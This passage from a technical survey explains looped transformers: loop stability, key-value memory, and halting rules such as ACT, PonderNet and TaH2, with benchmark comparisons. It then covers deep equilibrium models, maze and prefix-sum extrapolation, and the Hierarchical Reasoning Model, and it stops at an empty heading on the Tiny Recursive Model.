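Looping would be most useful if a model trained with a few loops could solve harder problems by running many more. In practice, accuracy usually levels off or falls as loops are added. Huginn's accuracy levels off at a point that depends on the prompt. On the difficult science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 loops with one example, and after 32 loops with 25 or more examples. Later loops are apparently more useful when the prompt contains more information to process.

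Ouro gets worse with more loops. Yang, Han and colleagues tested the smaller version on school maths, and it scored 77% with two loops, 75% with the four used in most of its training, and 58% with eight. To find out why, they trained tiny models with one looped layer to add four-digit numbers, using four loops in training and many more in tests.

The way they failed depended on where the layer rescales its vectors, an operation called normalisation that keeps numbers in a standard range. In one common arrangement, each loop computes

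new state = state + *f*(normalised state).

Nothing limits the sum, so the state grows with every loop and drifts away from the values that the model learned to interpret. In the alternative,

new state = normalised(state + *f*(state)),

the state stays within bounds, but after extra loops it settles at a value that gives wrong answers. Adding opening and closing layers made little difference to either problem. Penalising large changes from one loop to the next barely helped either. Training with random numbers of loops helped much more, though the state still drifted in the first arrangement, and training sometimes failed in the second.

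Yang, Han and colleagues therefore also trained the model to settle at a useful state. They used the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that describes how a small change in the state before a loop affects the state after it. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Near a state that another loop would leave unchanged, small errors shrink toward zero if the spectral radius is below 1. If it is 0.5, an error eventually halves with every loop, becoming about a thousand times smaller over ten loops.

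Computing the spectral radius exactly would be far too expensive for a language model. The researchers estimated it from the effect of *J* on a single vector *v*, and added the estimate to the training objective:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ‖*Jv*‖², with λ = 0.1.

The addition model then stayed at 100% accuracy for every number of loops they tried. Ouro improved as well, but the problem didn't go away:

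| Version of Ouro 1.4B | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 77% | 75% | 58% |
| Further training on maths | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| The same, with random loops and the stability term | 76% | 82% | 74% |

The additional training used up to 16 loops, so eight was now within the training range, but the model still did worse with eight than with four. The method only reduced how much the extra loops hurt performance.

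Other remedies change how each loop treats the old state. *Parcae* limits how much the step that feeds in the input can amplify the state. In the version that Huang, Shi and colleagues describe, the model multiplies each number in the state by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before it adds the input, which stops old values from building up. Hegazy and colleagues use a gate *g* instead, which decides for each number how much of the old state to keep:

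new state = *g* × old state + (1 − *g*) × output of the core.

At the start of training, *g* is about 0.98, so the core hardly changes the state, and the model gradually learns which numbers to overwrite. Because *g* depends on the current state and the input, the same layers can act differently in each loop. With equal computation, the smallest gated model slightly beat an ordinary model with 64% fewer parameters stored. The medium and large gated models were slightly worse than their ordinary counterparts after 10 billion training tokens, but the medium one overtook its counterpart when both were trained on 20 billion.

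### Latency and stored keys and values

The loops for one token normally have to run one after another, so four loops take about four times as long as one pass through the same block. This is unavoidable if the loops are meant to add serial steps. But a looped model needn't be much slower than an ordinary model that applies the same number of layers. Hegazy and colleagues' largest model took 10% longer to generate text than an ordinary model with similar arithmetic per token, and its peak memory use was 59% lower.

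Looping can also increase memory use, because each loop produces its own keys and values. At 32 loops, Huginn applies 132 layers, and each layer produces a key and a value of 5,280 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 2.8 megabytes per token, or about 11 gigabytes for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 7 gigabytes for the model's parameters.

Geiping and colleagues reduced this by storing the keys and values of only four loops at a time. The fifth loop overwrites the first, the sixth overwrites the second, and so on. By the same calculation, the memory for 4,096 tokens falls to 1.7 gigabytes. Huginn's score on a test of conversation didn't fall, although nobody had trained it to work this way. The keys and values from different loops are probably similar enough to replace one another, since the same layers produce them.

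*LoopCoder-v2* uses a design called the parallel loop transformer, which reduces memory use and waiting time. Later loops read the first loop's keys and values, along with their own for the most recent 64 tokens. Each token begins its second loop from the previous token's first-loop result instead of its own. The model can therefore run the second loop for one token at the same time as the first loop for the next, so generating a token takes about as long as a single pass.

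Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that this offset explains why using more than two loops hurt performance. Starting from another token's state introduces a mismatch of about the same size at every loop, while the benefit of each new loop shrinks. Their measurements of the models' internal states are consistent with this, but they didn't test it by training versions without the offset.

The offset also removes some of the serial depth that loops normally add. Information from the previous token can go through the block twice before the model makes its prediction, but information from the newest token goes through only once. If the newest token contains something essential, such as the last digit of a sum, the model has no more successive steps to use it than an ordinary transformer with the same layers.

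## Learning when to stop

A looped model could give an easy token two loops and a hard one eight, but it needs a halting rule for when to stop looping on each token. A good rule would save computation on easy tokens and avoid extra loops that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The rule can use the token's state after every loop, so it doesn't require an estimate of difficulty in advance.

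### Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet

The two standard methods train a small extra layer, called a halting head or gate, together with the rest of the model. Alex Graves introduced Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) in 2016, and the Universal Transformer later used it to vary the number of loops per token. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, describe a version for looped transformers. After loop *t*, the head turns the token's state *s*ₜ into a halting probability

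*h*ₜ = σ(*w*·*s*ₜ + *b*),

where training sets *w* and *b*, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The token stops at the first loop *n* for which

*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ ≥ 1 − ε.

Here ε is a small number, such as 0.01, that allows a token to stop after a single loop. If the sum had to reach 1, every token would need at least two loops, because σ is always less than 1.

The model makes its prediction from a weighted mixture of the states so far. Each state's weight is its halting probability, except that the last state gets the remainder, so that the weights sum to 1. If the halting probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the sum passes 0.99 at the third loop, and the model uses 0.2*s*₁ + 0.5*s*₂ + 0.3*s*₃.

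Without some pressure to stop, the model could keep every halting probability low and always run the maximum number of loops. ACT therefore adds a ponder cost, so that training minimises

prediction loss + τ × number of loops,

where the developer chooses τ.

PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, treats the head's output λₜ as the probability that a token stops after loop *t* if it hasn't stopped already. The probability that it stops exactly there is

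*p*ₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁).

If λ₁ is 0.3 and λ₂ is 0.5, for example, the token stops at the second loop with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Any probability left over goes to the last loop allowed. The model makes a separate prediction after each loop, and training minimises

Σ *p*ₜ × lossₜ + β × Σ *p*ₜ ln(*p*ₜ/*g*ₜ).

The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a fixed prior *g* that favours early stops. A common choice of prior makes stopping at each loop three-quarters as likely as stopping at the one before, which gives an average of 3.1 loops when the maximum is eight. The weight β sets how strongly training pulls the head towards the prior.

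At inference, PonderNet randomly samples the loop at which to stop from *p*. Ouro and other recent models usually add up the stopping probabilities and stop once the total reaches a threshold, such as 90%.

### Rules that need no training

A model can also stop without a trained head, using signals that its predictions and states already provide. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, compared several such rules. In this table, *q*ₜ stands for the model's probabilities for the possible answers after loop *t*, and *z*ₜ for the scores from which softmax computes them:

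| Signal | Formula | The model stops when it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | −Σ *q*ₜ ln *q*ₜ | Low |
| Top probability | Largest value in *q*ₜ | High |
| Margin | Gap between the two highest scores in *z*ₜ | High |
| Change in prediction | KL divergence between *q*ₜ and *q*ₜ₋₁ | Low |
| Change in scores | Length of *z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁ | Low |
| Change in state | Length of *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁ | Low |

The top three are confidence rules, much like the ones CALM applies between layers. The others are convergence rules, which need at least two loops because they compare one loop with the next. Geiping and colleagues used the change in prediction to decide when to stop Huginn. Neither kind of rule checks whether the answer is correct, and a model can converge on a wrong answer or give one with high confidence.

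### Predicted loops and actual loops

Developers often report the savings from halting as an average number of loops per token. In the Apple study *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) tested whether this average reflects the computation a model actually uses. They trained looped models from scratch, with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and at most eight loops.

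One of their examples is a token whose head predicts an average of 3.7 loops:

| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 to 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of stopping | 33% | 15% | 34% | 18% |
| Running total | 33% | 48% | 82% | 100% |
| Contribution to the average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.44 |

The contributions add up to an average of 3.7 loops. But the cumulative probability after seven loops is only 82%, so a rule with a 90% threshold runs all eight. The average is a poor guide to when this rule stops, because more than 10% of the probability is on the last loop.

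To find out how common such tokens are, Wu and colleagues trained halting heads in two ways, both using PonderNet's stopping probabilities and a prior. The first made a single prediction from a mixture of the states, as ACT does, but mixed all eight. The second scored the prediction after every loop, as PonderNet does. They compared both with a looped model of the same size that had no halting head. This model was trained with random numbers of loops, eight on average, and could run for any fixed number.

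They measured quality in bits per byte, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probability given to each correct token, divided by the length of the text in bytes. Lower is better, and their smallest and largest models differed by 0.24. The results for models with 370 million parameters were:

| | Trained on the mixture | Trained on every loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping threshold | 90% | 30% |
| Average loops predicted by the head | 3.74 | 4.07 |
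| Average loops run | 7.76 | 2.83 |
| Loops run by a batch of 32 tokens | 8.0 | 4.40 |
| Bits per byte compared with no head, at the same average | −0.006 | −0.022 |
| The same, at the loops run by the batch | – | −0.001 |

The head trained on the mixture predicted that tokens needed fewer than half the loops, but it saved only 3% of the loops. Lowering its threshold to 50% reduced the average to three loops per token, but the model was then 0.17 bits per byte worse than the model with no halting head running three loops. Once the head saved more than about one loop, the model without it did better.

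Wu and colleagues traced this to the training objective, which scores only the mixture of all eight states, so the model isn't trained to predict well when it stops partway. Even after all eight loops, reading only the last state instead of the mixture made the 370-million-parameter model about 0.18 bits per byte worse, while models trained on every loop got no worse.

Scoring every loop wasn't enough to make the early loops usable. The head's stopping probabilities also weight the losses, so training mostly improves the loops that already have high probabilities, and the others' predictions remain too poor to stop at. With a weak prior (β = 0.01), tokens ran for more than six loops even with a threshold of 5%. Raising β to 0.1 made the early loops usable, and the model beat the one with no head by 0.022 bits per byte at the same average number of loops.

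Only part of this lead came from choosing the right tokens to loop. When Wu and colleagues assigned the same numbers of loops to tokens at random in their smallest model, the lead shrank by about two-fifths. The rest came from the model performing better than its rival at every small number of loops, partly because the rival had seldom trained with so few. When they retrained the rival with four loops on average, the lead fell to about a third of its original size. At 370 million parameters, the model with the halting head only tied with one trained to always run three loops.

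There was little to gain from halting, because a 140-million-parameter model trained for three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained for eight. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring this difference before training a halting head, because it limits what the head can achieve. Their results may therefore underestimate the value of halting in models that benefit more from looping.

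### Batches and missing keys and values

A server usually generates many texts at once. With a batch of 32 texts, each pass sends 32 tokens through the layers together and continues until the last token stops. In the 370-million-parameter model trained on every loop, the average token stopped after 2.83 loops, but the average pass ran for 4.40. A model without a halting head gives almost the same quality when run for 4.40 loops, so the halting model's lead shrank from 0.022 to 0.001. With 770 million parameters, a lead of 0.003 remained, equivalent to generating about 9% more text per second at equal quality.

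The waiting also increases running time. With 32 texts, the 370-million-parameter model ran about 1.6 times as fast as it did with all eight loops, but it would have run about 2.3 times as fast if every token had stopped after the average number of loops. The speedup is smaller for larger passes. When the model read a 2,048-token prompt in one pass, at least one token needed six loops, and the model ran only 1.18 times as fast.

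One way to avoid waiting is to remove stopped tokens from the batch before each loop. When Wu and colleagues tried this during text generation, it made the model slower, because a loop over a few tokens takes about as long as a loop over 32. Another way is to replace a stopped token with a token from another text. This works in a looped model because every loop uses the same layers, so one pass can process tokens that are at different loops. Bae and colleagues relied on this method for the twofold speedup of Mixture-of-Recursions. Wu and colleagues note that this figure excludes the time to write keys and values. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis later applied the same method to Ouro and Huginn.

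A model that generates one text at a time doesn't have to wait, but it can lack keys and values that later tokens need. Suppose a token stops after three loops and a later token runs five. In its fourth and fifth loops, the later token needs the keys and values of earlier tokens at those loops, but the stopped token never produced any. In a batch, tokens that are ready to stop can keep running until the pass ends, so most of these keys and values exist.

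Leaving out the missing keys and values made the 370-million-parameter model 0.035 bits per byte worse than the one with no head. Computing them from the state at which the token stopped was even worse. Reusing those from the token's last loop, as Geiping and colleagues had done with Huginn, restored almost all of the model's lead, to 0.020 bits per byte, and took no measurable extra time.

Wu and colleagues don't know why reusing a stopped token's keys and values works so well. In their models, the keys would have changed by 13% to 18% on average in the loops that the token skipped, and the values by 20% to 26%. In Ouro, the changes are about twice as large, and reuse did no better than hiding every stopped token except the first token in the text. Developers therefore need to test reuse in each model.

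### How training the gate shapes the states it reads

Popescu and colleagues at the University of Cambridge asked whether a halting gate fails because it selects badly among the model's states or because training it together with the model makes those states poor.

The main test was arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 22, wrapping around after 22. Each expression had up to ten operations, and small transformers had to answer using at most six loops of a four-layer block. Some models learned a gate with PonderNet's objective. Others had no gate and trained with fixed loss weights of 0.30 for the first loop, 0.21 for the second and so on, with the remainder on the last. After training, a simple confidence rule determined when these models stopped.

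This table shows the average number of loops each model needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weights | Margin between the top two scores | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| With a gate of one layer | The gate | 2.80 | Never reached |
| With a gate of two layers | The gate | 3.58 | Never reached |

To find the cause, they froze finished models and trained new gates on them, so that the gates couldn't affect the states. The new gates worked well on models trained with fixed weights, but did no better than the old ones on models that had trained with a gate. One model that had trained with a gate answered only 76% correctly even when it ran all six loops, while a model trained with fixed weights got 100%. Neither model stopped early, so bad timing can't explain the gap.

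This is strong evidence that the states were the problem, at least on this task. The advantage was smaller on parity, where models trained with fixed weights reached 99.6% accuracy in 1.3 loops on average and models with a one-layer gate took 1.8.

The Apple results fit this explanation. A strong prior holds the stopping probabilities close to fixed values, so the weights on the losses are also nearly fixed. But if the prior is too strong, the head can no longer adjust the number of loops to each token. When Wu and colleagues raised β to 1, their halting head stopped nearly every token after the same number of loops. Using fixed weights with a separate stopping rule avoids this tradeoff.

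Popescu and colleagues also tried their rules on the two released Ouro models, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. In each of the 12 cases, they compared Ouro's own gate with the untrained rule that did best on a separate set of questions. The untrained rule was more accurate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. On a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, for instance, the smaller Ouro scored 72.8% with 3.94 loops using its gate, and 72.9% with 3.13 loops using an untrained rule based on the change in its state.

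Many of the differences were small, and the best rule varied by benchmark, so a developer would have to choose a rule for each task. The results show that Ouro's gate has no clear advantage over simple rules, but they don't show that any one rule is better than the gate.

### Why the two studies disagree about Ouro

Popescu and colleagues report that stopping early makes Ouro 1.2 to 2 times as fast, whereas Wu and colleagues found that batching removes nearly all of the saving. They tested it under different conditions:

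| | Cambridge | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
| Task | Multiple-choice questions | Predicting ordinary text |
| Stopping decision | One per question | One per token |
| Loss of quality with Ouro's gate | 0.5 to 1.6 points of accuracy | At most 0.0005 bits per byte |
| Average loops, out of 4 | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.55 |
| Loops run by a pass over 32 tokens | Not measured | 3.96 |

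With Apple's settings, the average token skipped 11% of its loops, but a pass over 32 tokens skipped only 1%. At the lowest threshold tested, the average token ran 2.44 loops and the pass ran 3.61. Apple's results for the smaller Ouro model were similar, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

The Cambridge speedups for Ouro also seem to assume that nothing has to wait. The paper's abstract refers to measured latency, but the text calls the Ouro figures estimates, and every speedup equals four divided by the average number of loops. On one science test, for example, the model averaged 2.53 loops with the gate, and 4/2.53 gives the reported speedup of 1.58. The paper gives no batch size.

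The savings on the arithmetic task appear to be measured. Cutting the average from 6 loops to 1.26 made the small model 1.36 times as fast, much less than the drop in loops suggests, because the loops were only part of the running time. A stopping rule based on the change in state made the model slower than running all 6 loops, because the rule seldom stopped early and took time to compute.

Both studies can therefore be right about the conditions they tested. Early stopping can save time when a model handles one question at a time and a small loss of accuracy is acceptable, but it saves little on a busy server that waits for the slowest token in each batch. According to Wu and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues found in 2026 that their own early-stopping method, when processing 32 texts at once, was slower than running four loops for every token.

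### Training on whether another loop helps

A more recent method trains the halting decision directly on how much another loop helps. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) first measured how many tokens benefit from a second loop, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an ordinary model converted into a looped one that ran all its layers twice, as in Ouro. The second loop improved the loss on only 26% of tokens. It made the loss worse on 22% and changed it by no more than 0.001 on the other 52%.

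Their method, TaH2, trains the model and a small "decider" together:

1. After each loop, the decider estimates whether the token should continue. The token stops if the estimate is below 0.5, in training as well as in use.
2. If a token stops, training runs one more loop anyway, only to see what would have happened. The gain is the loss before that loop minus the loss after it.
3. Training ranks the tokens by gain and labels the largest gains "continue", until they account for 99% of the total. The rest get "stop", so tiny improvements don't count.
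4. The decider learns from these labels, and mistakes matter more when the gain is far from the cutoff.

Ouro's developers also trained its gate on measured improvements, but only in a second stage, with the rest of the model frozen. In TaH2, the model learns to predict well at the loops where its tokens stop.

The results on ten benchmarks in maths, programming, science and tool use were:

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | Maximum loops | Average accuracy | FLOPs per token |
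| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 37.7% | 1× |
| Ouro's design, every token looped | 2 | 37.3% | 1.91× |
| TaH2, every token looped | 2 | 39.4% | 1.99× |
| TaH2 | 2 | 40.6% | 1.21× |
| TaH2 | 8 | 42.5% | 2.37× |

Looping fewer tokens saved computation and improved accuracy, as we would expect if the second loop harms about a fifth of tokens. When both models used about 192 trillion FLOPs per answer on competition maths, TaH2 scored 15.4% and the ordinary model 12.0%. TaH2 remained ahead with 4 and 8 billion parameters. However, training it takes more computation than ordinary training. The weak results for Ouro's design also come from converting a finished model, not from the released Ouro.

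You et al. also measured serving time, using software that lets tokens at different loops share a pass. With four texts at once, answering took 30% longer than with the ordinary model, compared with 119% longer when every token looped twice. The batch was much smaller than Apple's 32, but the result shows that batching needn't cancel the saving if the software is designed for halting.

### Why some developers fix the number of loops

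Despite such results, some developers give every token the same number of loops in training. Deng and colleagues did so for LT2, a family of looped models with cheaper forms of attention, and gave three reasons:

- **Unstable training.** The decision to stop is all or nothing, so training has to use a smooth approximation. This ties the ponder cost to the prediction loss in ways that can suddenly change the average number of loops.
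- **Sensitivity to the ponder cost.** A small change in its weight τ can make every token stop after one loop or run to the maximum.
- **Lost speed.** Tokens in a batch stop at different times, which causes the waiting described above.

Wu and colleagues' tests of ACT, with seven values of τ from 0.0001 to 1, support the point about sensitivity. At the two lowest values, nearly every token ran about eight loops. At the three highest, every token stopped after one loop with almost any threshold. The number of loops varied much from token to token only at the two middle values, and even then the model without a halting head did as well once the average fell to about 6.5 loops.

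Halting can also complicate reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate many attempts. Fast software for generating them usually assumes that every token takes the same path through the network. Popescu and colleagues report that Ouro's developers gave this mismatch as one reason reinforcement learning had brought little improvement.

A developer can also train a model with a fixed number of loops and then run fewer of them for every token. According to Wu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did this in 2026 and adjusted the predictions to recover the lost quality. All tokens get the same number of loops, so none has to wait for another, but hard tokens get no extra loops.

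### Whether more loops go to harder problems

On the Cambridge arithmetic task, the number of operations gives an independent measure of difficulty. After every loop, the predictions of models trained with fixed weights were less certain for expressions with more operations, and the ordering was almost perfect. This also held for expressions longer than any in training. The distance the state moved in each loop was a much less reliable sign of difficulty. The learned gates also assigned more loops to harder expressions, but this didn't help much when the later states were poor.

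In ordinary text, difficulty and benefit from looping aren't the same. Wu and colleagues divided tokens into five equal groups by their loss after eight loops. For the 370-million-parameter model trained on every loop, the results were:

| | Easiest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Hardest fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loops run | 2.06 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.21 |
| Fall in loss from one loop to eight | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

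The hardest tokens got the most loops, but tokens of medium difficulty benefited most from extra loops. Many of the hardest tokens are probably unpredictable, such as an unfamiliar name at the start of a story. A rule that stops when the model is confident will tend to waste loops on such tokens, because the model never becomes confident about them.

Ouro's gate follows the benefit more closely. Wu and colleagues set a very low threshold, grouped the tokens by the loop at which the gate stopped them, and measured the average loss after every loop:

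| Gate stopped after | Share of tokens | Loss after loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 loop | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 loops | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 loops | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 loops | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

In each group that ran more than one loop, the last loop before stopping reduced the loss by more than 1. Another loop, if one was available, would have reduced it by less than 0.05. The gate therefore stopped most tokens about when their predictions settled. Its choices lowered the loss by 0.30 bits per byte compared with assigning the same average number of loops without regard to the token. Wu and colleagues found a gain of only 0.008 in their small model. The gain was larger in Ouro because its predictions improve much more from loop to loop.

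Training on measured gains may have helped Ouro's gate as well, but the evidence is mixed. In TaH2, tokens to which the decider gave higher scores for continuing gained more from a second loop on average, and the gain was close to zero at the cutoff of 0.5. But when Popescu and colleagues added gates to frozen arithmetic models, the gates trained on measured gains stopped later than those trained with PonderNet's objective and were no more accurate.

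## Iterating to a stable answer: equilibrium models and small puzzle solvers

The convergence rules described above stop a trained model once another loop would hardly change its state. Deep equilibrium models build this idea into their design by defining the network's output as a state that another loop would not change.

### Deep equilibrium models

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, started from an observation about networks that apply the same layer many times. Later applications change the state less and less, until it barely moves. They therefore dropped the fixed number of layers and defined the output by an equation:

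*z* = *f*(*z*, *x*).

Here *x* is the input, *z* is the state and *f* is a layer or a small block of layers. A state that satisfies the equation is a fixed point of *f*. If a looped network converges, it approaches such a state as it keeps looping.

A one-variable example shows why some inputs take longer than others. Let *f*(*z*, *x*) = *wxz* + 1, where the only weight, *w*, is 1. The fixed point is then 1/(1 − *x*). Suppose that *z* starts at 0 and the computation stops once an iteration changes *z* by less than 0.001:

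| | *x* = 0.2 | *x* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed point | 1.25 | 10 |
| First four values of *z* | 1, 1.2, 1.24, 1.248 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.439 |
| Iterations before stopping | 6 | 67 |
| Remaining error | 0.00008 | 0.009 |

Each iteration multiplies the remaining error by *x*, so the second input takes eleven times as many iterations under the same rule. Its iteration also stops with a much larger error, because each step covers only a tenth of the remaining distance. A small change between iterations therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer is close. If *x* is 1.1, *z* grows without limit, even though *z* = −10 satisfies the equation. In a network, the spectral radius of the Jacobian plays much the same role as *x*.

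Bai and colleagues rewrote the equation as *f*(*z*, *x*) − *z* = 0 and used a root solver, a standard algorithm for finding where a function equals zero, instead of simply iterating. Newton's method, for example, draws a straight line along the function's slope and moves to where that line crosses zero. It solves the example above in one step for either input because the function is a straight line. A network's function is curved and has thousands of dimensions, so Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which takes several steps and approximates the slope from earlier steps. The solver stops when the difference between *f*(*z*, *x*) and *z* is small enough or it reaches a maximum number of steps.

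The number of iterations can therefore vary without a halting head. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that it depends on both the network and the difficulty of the input. But difficulty here only means slow convergence. In Bai and colleagues' language models, the solver solved for one fixed point for a whole sequence of tokens, so the number of steps wasn't set separately for each token.

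Training would normally require storing the result of every solver step. Implicit differentiation avoids this by calculating directly how the fixed point moves when a weight changes. In one dimension,

d*z*/d*w* = (∂*f*/∂*w*) / (1 − ∂*f*/∂*z*).

The numerator is the effect of the weight on a single application of *f*. The denominator accounts for that effect feeding back through repeated applications. When *x* is 0.9 in the example, the numerator is 9 and the denominator is 0.1, so the derivative is 90. For a network, the denominator is a matrix, and a second solver does the equivalent of the division. The method needs only the final state, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

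In experiments on a large collection of Wikipedia articles, the main benefit of an equilibrium transformer was lower memory use. It used 2.7 gigabytes, compared with 8.5 for a 16-layer transformer of about the same size, and reached nearly the same perplexity (24.2 versus 24.3). However, equilibrium transformers took 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.8 times as long to run. The solver also needed more steps as training went on.

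### Training on small problems and solving larger ones

A network that has learned a repeatable procedure should be able to solve larger problems by running for longer. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* on mazes and on prefix sums, which are the running parities described earlier. They built networks that repeat a four-layer block and trained them on small problems. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger test mazes when run for 20 iterations and over 70% when run for 25. Ordinary networks of similar depth did worse and could not be run for longer.

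Running for much longer caused these networks to fail, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called overthinking. They made two changes:

- **Recall.** The network receives the original problem again at every iteration, as Huginn does, so it can't lose track of it.
- **Progressive training.** The network runs for a random number of iterations, and training then teaches it to improve on whatever state it has reached. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at, say, the fifth iteration.

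With these changes, networks trained with at most 30 iterations kept improving for hundreds or thousands of iterations. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with both changes averaged 97% accuracy, those with recall alone averaged 83%, and those without recall failed. A network with recall also went back to solving the maze in its input after the researchers replaced its state halfway through with one from a different maze.

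Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed an explanation based on path independence, which means that a network ends up in the same state wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing *z* with (*z* + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting number, while repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number and the number of steps. Extra iterations bring the first process closer to 1, but the second never settles.

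To measure path independence, the researchers ran a network on each problem twice, the second time starting from the final state of a different problem, and compared the directions of the two results. A score of 1 means the results point the same way. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, while one that scored 0.32 solved 87%. When they searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the first network still solved every maze and the second solved none.

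They also retrained 12 networks to test whether path independence causes the better results. Starting the networks from random states during training, or running them for random numbers of iterations, made them more path independent and more accurate on longer problems. Penalising path independence made them less path independent and less accurate. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the changes could have affected accuracy in other ways. Huginn's training also used both kinds of randomness, though random starting states brought language models no consistent benefit.

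The networks can answer correctly without settling at a single state. One of Anil and colleagues' maze networks ended in a repeating cycle of states and was still almost always right.

These are the main results of the three studies:

| Study | Task | Training size | Test size | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Prefix sums | 32 bits | 40 to 44 bits | Over 90% |
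| | Mazes | 9 × 9 | 13 × 13 | Over 70% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Prefix sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% |
| | Mazes | 9 × 9 | 59 × 59 | 97% |
| | Mazes | 9 × 9 | 201 × 201 | 74% |
| Anil and colleagues | Prefix sums | 32 bits | 64 bits | 100% |
| | Mazes | 9 × 9 | 25 × 25 | 100% |

Both tasks suit this approach unusually well. A network can solve a maze by repeatedly applying one local rule, such as filling in dead ends, everywhere in the maze, and a larger maze only requires more repetitions. Few questions in ordinary language can be answered by repeating a local rule in this way.

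### Attractors and fixed-point attention

Researchers have recently returned to equilibrium models for reasoning, and much of the new work concerns attractors, states that nearby states move towards. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), Equilibrium Reasoners trains a network so that its fixed points are solutions to the problem, while the Contraction Mapping Model forces the network to converge. Training can still be unstable. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), which describes a puzzle solver with 6.8 million parameters, reports a Sudoku run in which accuracy collapsed between the best evaluation and the last.

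In *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention*, Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis (2026) iterate only the attention part of each layer. The values stay fixed, but each iteration computes new queries and keys from the previous result, so the model can revise which tokens it attends to before it runs the feedforward block. To make convergence more likely, they mix 80% of the new result with 20% of the old state at each iteration. A token stops when its state changes by less than a set fraction, or after 100 iterations. The median input took 5 iterations, and 1% took more than 14.

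They compared this design with BERT-Base, a 12-layer model that reads text but doesn't write it. The average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 88.4, which is a very large gain for an increase from 37 billion to 56 billion FLOPs. But the gains reported for individual tasks seem inconsistent with that average. The two largest were 12.8 and 12.2 points, and two other tasks gained only 1.5 and 2.6. The remaining five would have to average about 12.4 points, more than the second-largest gain.

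The advantage was also much smaller against other adaptive methods. A version with learned halting scored 88.4 on a combined measure of accuracy at three computing budgets, against 87.9 for a Universal Transformer with halting. Batching was again a problem. The model took 36% longer than BERT-Base to process a single text, but in batches of 64 it processed 63% fewer tokens per second. An ordinary 18-layer transformer was also considerably faster than the model in batches.

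### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025, small networks that improve an answer in rounds attracted wide attention for their results on puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a 27-million-parameter network (HRM) made of two four-layer transformers. The low-level transformer updates its state several times while the high-level state stays the same. The high-level transformer then uses the result to update once, and the low-level one begins another round of updates with the new high-level state. This schedule is meant to keep the network from settling too early, because further iterations don't change a state that has reached a fixed point.

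In the main experiments, each round has two low-level updates and one high-level update, performed twice. This makes six updates of four layers each, or 24 layers. Up to 16 rounds give a total depth of 384 layers. Training works as follows:

1. The network runs one round and gives a complete answer.
2. Training compares this with the correct answer and adjusts the weights immediately.
3. The next round starts from the state that the last one reached, but training doesn't work backwards into earlier rounds.
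4. A small extra layer estimates whether it is better to stop or continue. Stopping earns a reward of 1 if the answer is completely correct and 0 if it isn't.

Within each round, training backpropagates through only the last update of each transformer. This amounts to leaving out the denominator in the formula for implicit differentiation. In the one-variable example with *x* = 0.9, the shortcut gives a derivative of 9 instead of 90, though the sign is right.

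Wang and colleagues compare the stopping decision to switching between System 1 and System 2. But Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, points out that HRM stops early only in training, to move on to a new puzzle sooner, and runs all 16 rounds in tests. The benchmark scores therefore come from a deep network that spends the same computation on every puzzle.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

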